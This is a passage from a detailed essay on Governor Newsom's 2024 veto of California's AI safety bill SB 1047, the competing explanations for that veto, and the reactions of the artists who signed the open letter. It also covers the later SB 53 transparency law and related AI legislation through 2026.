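Alexander's better argument was about Ball's offer. Senator Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 to satisfy its critics, but Alexander thought the big tech companies had ignored the concessions and kept saying the bill would ruin California. He asked whether any group of opponents would really accept a slightly weaker version, and said it was up to Ball to show that one would.

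Both men could claim some success with SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed in 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, which are two of Ball's three pieces. Its supporters had to give up the third, outside audits. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 too, with a broad coalition, and Revanur argues that the relationships and attention left over from SB 1047 made it much easier to pass. She concedes that SB 1047 may have been too aggressive too soon.

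The new coalition did argue differently. Encode (2025) and its allies wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53 on 24 September 2025, exactly a year after the artists' letter. They began with the damage social media had done to young people, and warned that the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. The National Organization for Women and Fund Her had made the same comparison in 2024. This argument is very different from one about biological weapons, and Ball could fairly have called it the start of the drift he had predicted. But SB 53 itself was still about the most advanced AI models, and was nothing like the omnibus bill Wiblin had imagined.

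Revanur responds to the worry about dilution by saying that Encode keeps strict internal limits on what it will support. For instance, when a partner asks Encode to back a child safety bill, Calvin checks how the bill would affect free speech. Revanur also admits that uniting such different groups against a common enemy is much easier than uniting them behind a common proposal.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the opposite criticism to Ball's, arguing that the movement raised the alarm before it had a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action.

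## The veto and what the signers did next

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday, 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his message to the State Senate, he agreed with much of what the bill's supporters had said about the danger but rejected their solution. He did not mention the artists or any other group that had lobbied him.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He saw the central question as whether the law should choose which AI models to cover by the cost and amount of computing used to develop them or by the risks they actually pose.

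SB 1047 covered expensive models, and Newsom thought this could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". In the same sentence, he worried about holding back innovation. That seems at odds with his first concern, because a law that also covered small models would have burdened many more companies.

He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. On this view, a huge model that answers customers' complaints may need fewer rules than a small one that helps run a power grid. This makes sense for faulty decisions by AI, but it doesn't help much with the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the example of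 al-Qaeda adapting a Meta model for terrorism. A law aimed at users would then have to regulate al-Qaeda, which would be unlikely to obey it.

In his last objection, Newsom refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, by which he seems to have meant a study of what the systems can do and how quickly they are improving. But he also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He did not mention the bill's effect on open-source developers, his most specific worry at the Dreamforce conference 12 days earlier.

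Newsom announced his own plan the same day. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published by his office, named three experts who would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, often called the "godmother of AI"; Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Newsom also signed a bill that told the state's emergency services office to study how AI could threaten critical infrastructure. His office listed the other AI bills he had signed that month, including the two digital replica bills and AB 2013, the training data bill that the voice actors had requested along with SB 1047.

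Li was a provocative choice because she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told Politico it was "ironic" to put the bill's outspoken critics in charge of guardrails, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI, and that Big Tech still had the most say. Both statements appear in Politico's analysis of the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024).

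### Other explanations for the veto

Few supporters of the bill believed Newsom's veto message. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, went through it line by line and concluded that Newsom would have been even likelier to veto a bill that covered small models. He noted that Newsom had first worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on small developers, then faulted it for not covering them. Senator Wiener said he would have welcomed such criticism while there was still time to change the bill. Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who thought even part of the message was sincere.

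Newsom's complaint about small models looks like an excuse. His concern for innovation is easier to believe, because he had expressed it at Dreamforce and made a similar argument when he rejected limits on self-driving trucks. He may have sincerely thought SB 1047 was bad for California but explained his reasons poorly.

Many critics thought technology investors had persuaded Newsom to veto the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), more than half a dozen tech executives and investors, including Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to recall him. Salesforce's Marc Benioff, who interviewed Newsom at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. White and Korte report that the bill's opponents hired lobbying firms, some of them run by people with ties to the governor. Transformer's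 opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names one such lobbyist, Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant who worked for Andreessen Horowitz.

So the opponents had access to Newsom, and he had reasons to want to please them. But nobody has produced evidence that a donor changed Newsom's mind, or an account of what Conway said to him about the bill. Transformer points out that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, but OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on the bill, so his investments don't settle the matter. Newsom had also defied the industry that year by signing limits on "addictive feeds" for children. His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, told Politico that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

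Even without Conway's donations, Newsom would have listened to tech companies because California had recently gone from a huge budget surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that he was unlikely to defy the industry behind the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue.

There is less evidence that political ambition motivated the veto. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering tech donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. She knew California politics well, but she was judging Newsom's motives just after he had vetoed her former boss's bill. Ambition could also have led Newsom to sign, since most Californians supported the bill and Hollywood has donors too. It explains the veto only if he thought tech money would help him more.

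These explanations are compatible, and each may be partly true. Newsom could have believed that the bill would hurt the state's most important industry partly because friends and donors had been telling him so for months.

### Newsom and the signers

Some of the artists had seen the replica bills as what Lovely's anonymous contact called "intentional misdirection" before a veto. Others trusted Newsom, and Jason George called himself "a huge Gavin Newsom fan".

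After the veto, Salladay cited the new protections for performers' likenesses when defending Newsom's record. That fits the suspicion, but a spokesperson would probably have cited them whatever the governor's motives were. The timing suggests that Newsom wasn't trying to fool performers, since he voiced his doubts about SB 1047 to a conference audience on the same day he signed the replica bills. He also had an ordinary reason to sign them, since a powerful union had asked him to.

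The signing ceremony at the union is the closest documented contact between Newsom and people who signed the open letter, but there are no reports of whether anyone there mentioned SB 1047 to him. After that, the only known direct contact about the bill between Newsom and a signer was Sean Astin's personal letter.

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that he had stood backstage at Dreamforce while two AI leaders debated whether he should sign SB 1047, one saying "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not".

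In the MLex commentary *California governor sides with Silicon Valley over Hollywood*, Miller (2024) presented the veto as a choice between two industries and wrote that Newsom had faced the unusual problem of weighing the interests of both.

### The reaction

In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence. He said the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. But he was glad that Newsom had accepted that the risks were real, and he praised campaigners "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" for finding their voice.

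The bill's co-sponsors criticized the veto more bluntly. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble", and Olle blamed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice promised to keep fighting.

SAG-AFTRA was gentler with the governor. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, a spokesperson said that people were already experiencing the dangers of AI and that regulation was urgently needed, but did not criticize Newsom, whose signature the union would need again.

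After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote an essay for TIME, *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, and told readers to "follow the money". They argued that tech companies and investors had hired expensive lobbyists to warn that the bill would hurt innovation, and that Newsom had repeated the warning. They said the chemical industry had used the same argument to defeat rules on PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that are now in people's water and bodies. They also argued that safety rules would push companies to innovate in safety, and that investors don't want this because it doesn't bring in profits.

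Newsom did mention innovation in his message, so that part of the essay is fair, but its most serious accusation is unfair. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt wrote that Newsom had publicly claimed that the harms the bill aimed to prevent were not based in "science and fact". Newsom actually wrote that experts were informing policymakers about "risk management practices that are rooted in science and fact", and a few lines earlier he had explicitly disagreed with people who say there is no problem to solve. He was asking for better evidence about how to regulate, which may have been a delaying tactic, but he wasn't denying the danger.

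They also wrote that Newsom was "in effect" refusing to prevent catastrophes until they had happened. They acknowledged that he said the opposite, but called his statement "doublespeak". This criticism is fairer because it concerns what he did. He agreed that the state couldn't wait, then vetoed the only bill on his desk that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

Parts of the essay closely follow the artists' letter. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt repeated the "overwhelming majorities" and the 77 percent, then asked, "Why would the Governor refuse to sign it into law?" The artists had asked almost the same question after the same two facts. Lovely's source said one of the signers wrote the letter, so the overlap could mean that Ruffalo or Gordon-Levitt wrote it. They might also have reused a text they had signed, or the same person could have helped with both.

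They ended the essay by promising to "fight in greater numbers" the next time a bill like SB 1047 came up for a vote.

### The next bill

The next bill came up within a year. The California Governor's Office (2025) released a draft of the experts' report on 18 March and the final version on 17 June. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes based their recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". They wanted companies to disclose how they test for danger and what they do about it. They also wanted a system for reporting accidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who report a danger when no existing law has been broken.

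Wiener turned these ideas into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Governor's Office praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), using the same adjective Wiener had used for SB 1047.

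SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to a letter from Encode and its allies supporting it, the largest developers must follow the safety plans they publish and release the results of their catastrophic risk tests before releasing a model. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from companies that don't comply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

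SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, yearly audits or ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it can comply with SB 53 much more easily than it could have complied with SB 1047.

The new law, SB 53, also casts doubt on the reasons Newsom gave in 2024. He had objected that SB 1047 singled out the biggest models and ignored how they were used, but SB 53 does both. He got the expert study he had asked for, and it may have changed his mind. But the difference companies would have noticed most was that SB 53 required less of them, so the weight of SB 1047's duties was probably a larger part of his objection than his veto message suggests. Olle's doubts about the experts proved too pessimistic, though the law they inspired was much milder than the one she had backed.

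Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, describes "a tumultuous year of negotiations" before SB 53 passed. There is no public sign that the artists campaigned for it as they had for SB 1047. The 23 organizations behind Encode's letter were mostly groups concerned with children, young people and online privacy, and neither SAG-AFTRA nor any artists' group was among them. Some signers may have supported SB 53 individually, but the larger fight that Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt had promised did not take place in public.

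Other states have since built on SB 53. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. California's campaigners had won such a requirement in SB 1047 but lost it when Newsom vetoed the bill.

### The signers after 2024

Gordon-Levitt kept campaigning on AI but shifted his focus to children. He made a video for The New York Times criticizing Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over chatbots that offered children what he called "synthetic intimacy". He said that, as the father of an 8-year-old, he was "livid".

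In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have required companion chatbots to meet basic safety requirements before companies could offer them to minors. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Newsom signed a different chatbot bill, which Gordon-Levitt called a "do-nothing bill" full of loopholes.

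In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared' to Sign AI Regulation*, Gordon-Levitt said Newsom had been "too scared" to sign the stronger bill, AB 1064. He noted that just weeks before the deadline, tech companies had launched super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited money, to attack candidates who might regulate AI. He thought Newsom feared for his chances of becoming president. This repeated the 2024 theory that Newsom's ambition explained his veto, and the evidence was still mostly timing. The theory also has to explain why Newsom signed SB 53 only two weeks before he vetoed AB 1064, when the same funds could have punished him for signing it. Gordon-Levitt added that there was "a lot to like" about Newsom, particularly his opposition to Donald Trump.

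Astin was on better terms with the governor. By then he was SAG-AFTRA's president, and that same month he and Crabtree-Ireland thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, another law protecting performers' likenesses. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported the union's message, which included the line "California Stands With Performers".

The union's largest later campaign was also about likenesses. By June 2026, 16,000 people had signed a SAG-AFTRA letter asking Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against AI deepfakes, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026). That is more than a hundred times the number who signed the artists' letter when it came out, although a union can collect names from its members much more easily than a campaign can recruit film stars. Artists organized another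 open letter about AI and copyright in 2025, and CBS News named Ben Stiller and Guillermo del Toro among its signers.

By September 2026, many people in the tech industry were warning that AI could destroy humanity. Entertainment labor groups responded by urging the public "to stay focused on what's already happening", according to a Verge report quoted in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026). Two years earlier, the leaders of the actors' union had signed a letter about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

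Individual signers still occasionally addressed the larger danger, as Gordon-Levitt did when he signed the petition against developing superintelligence. None is known to have done so under the name Artists4SafeAI, and there is no record of another letter, statement or campaign from the website after the veto.
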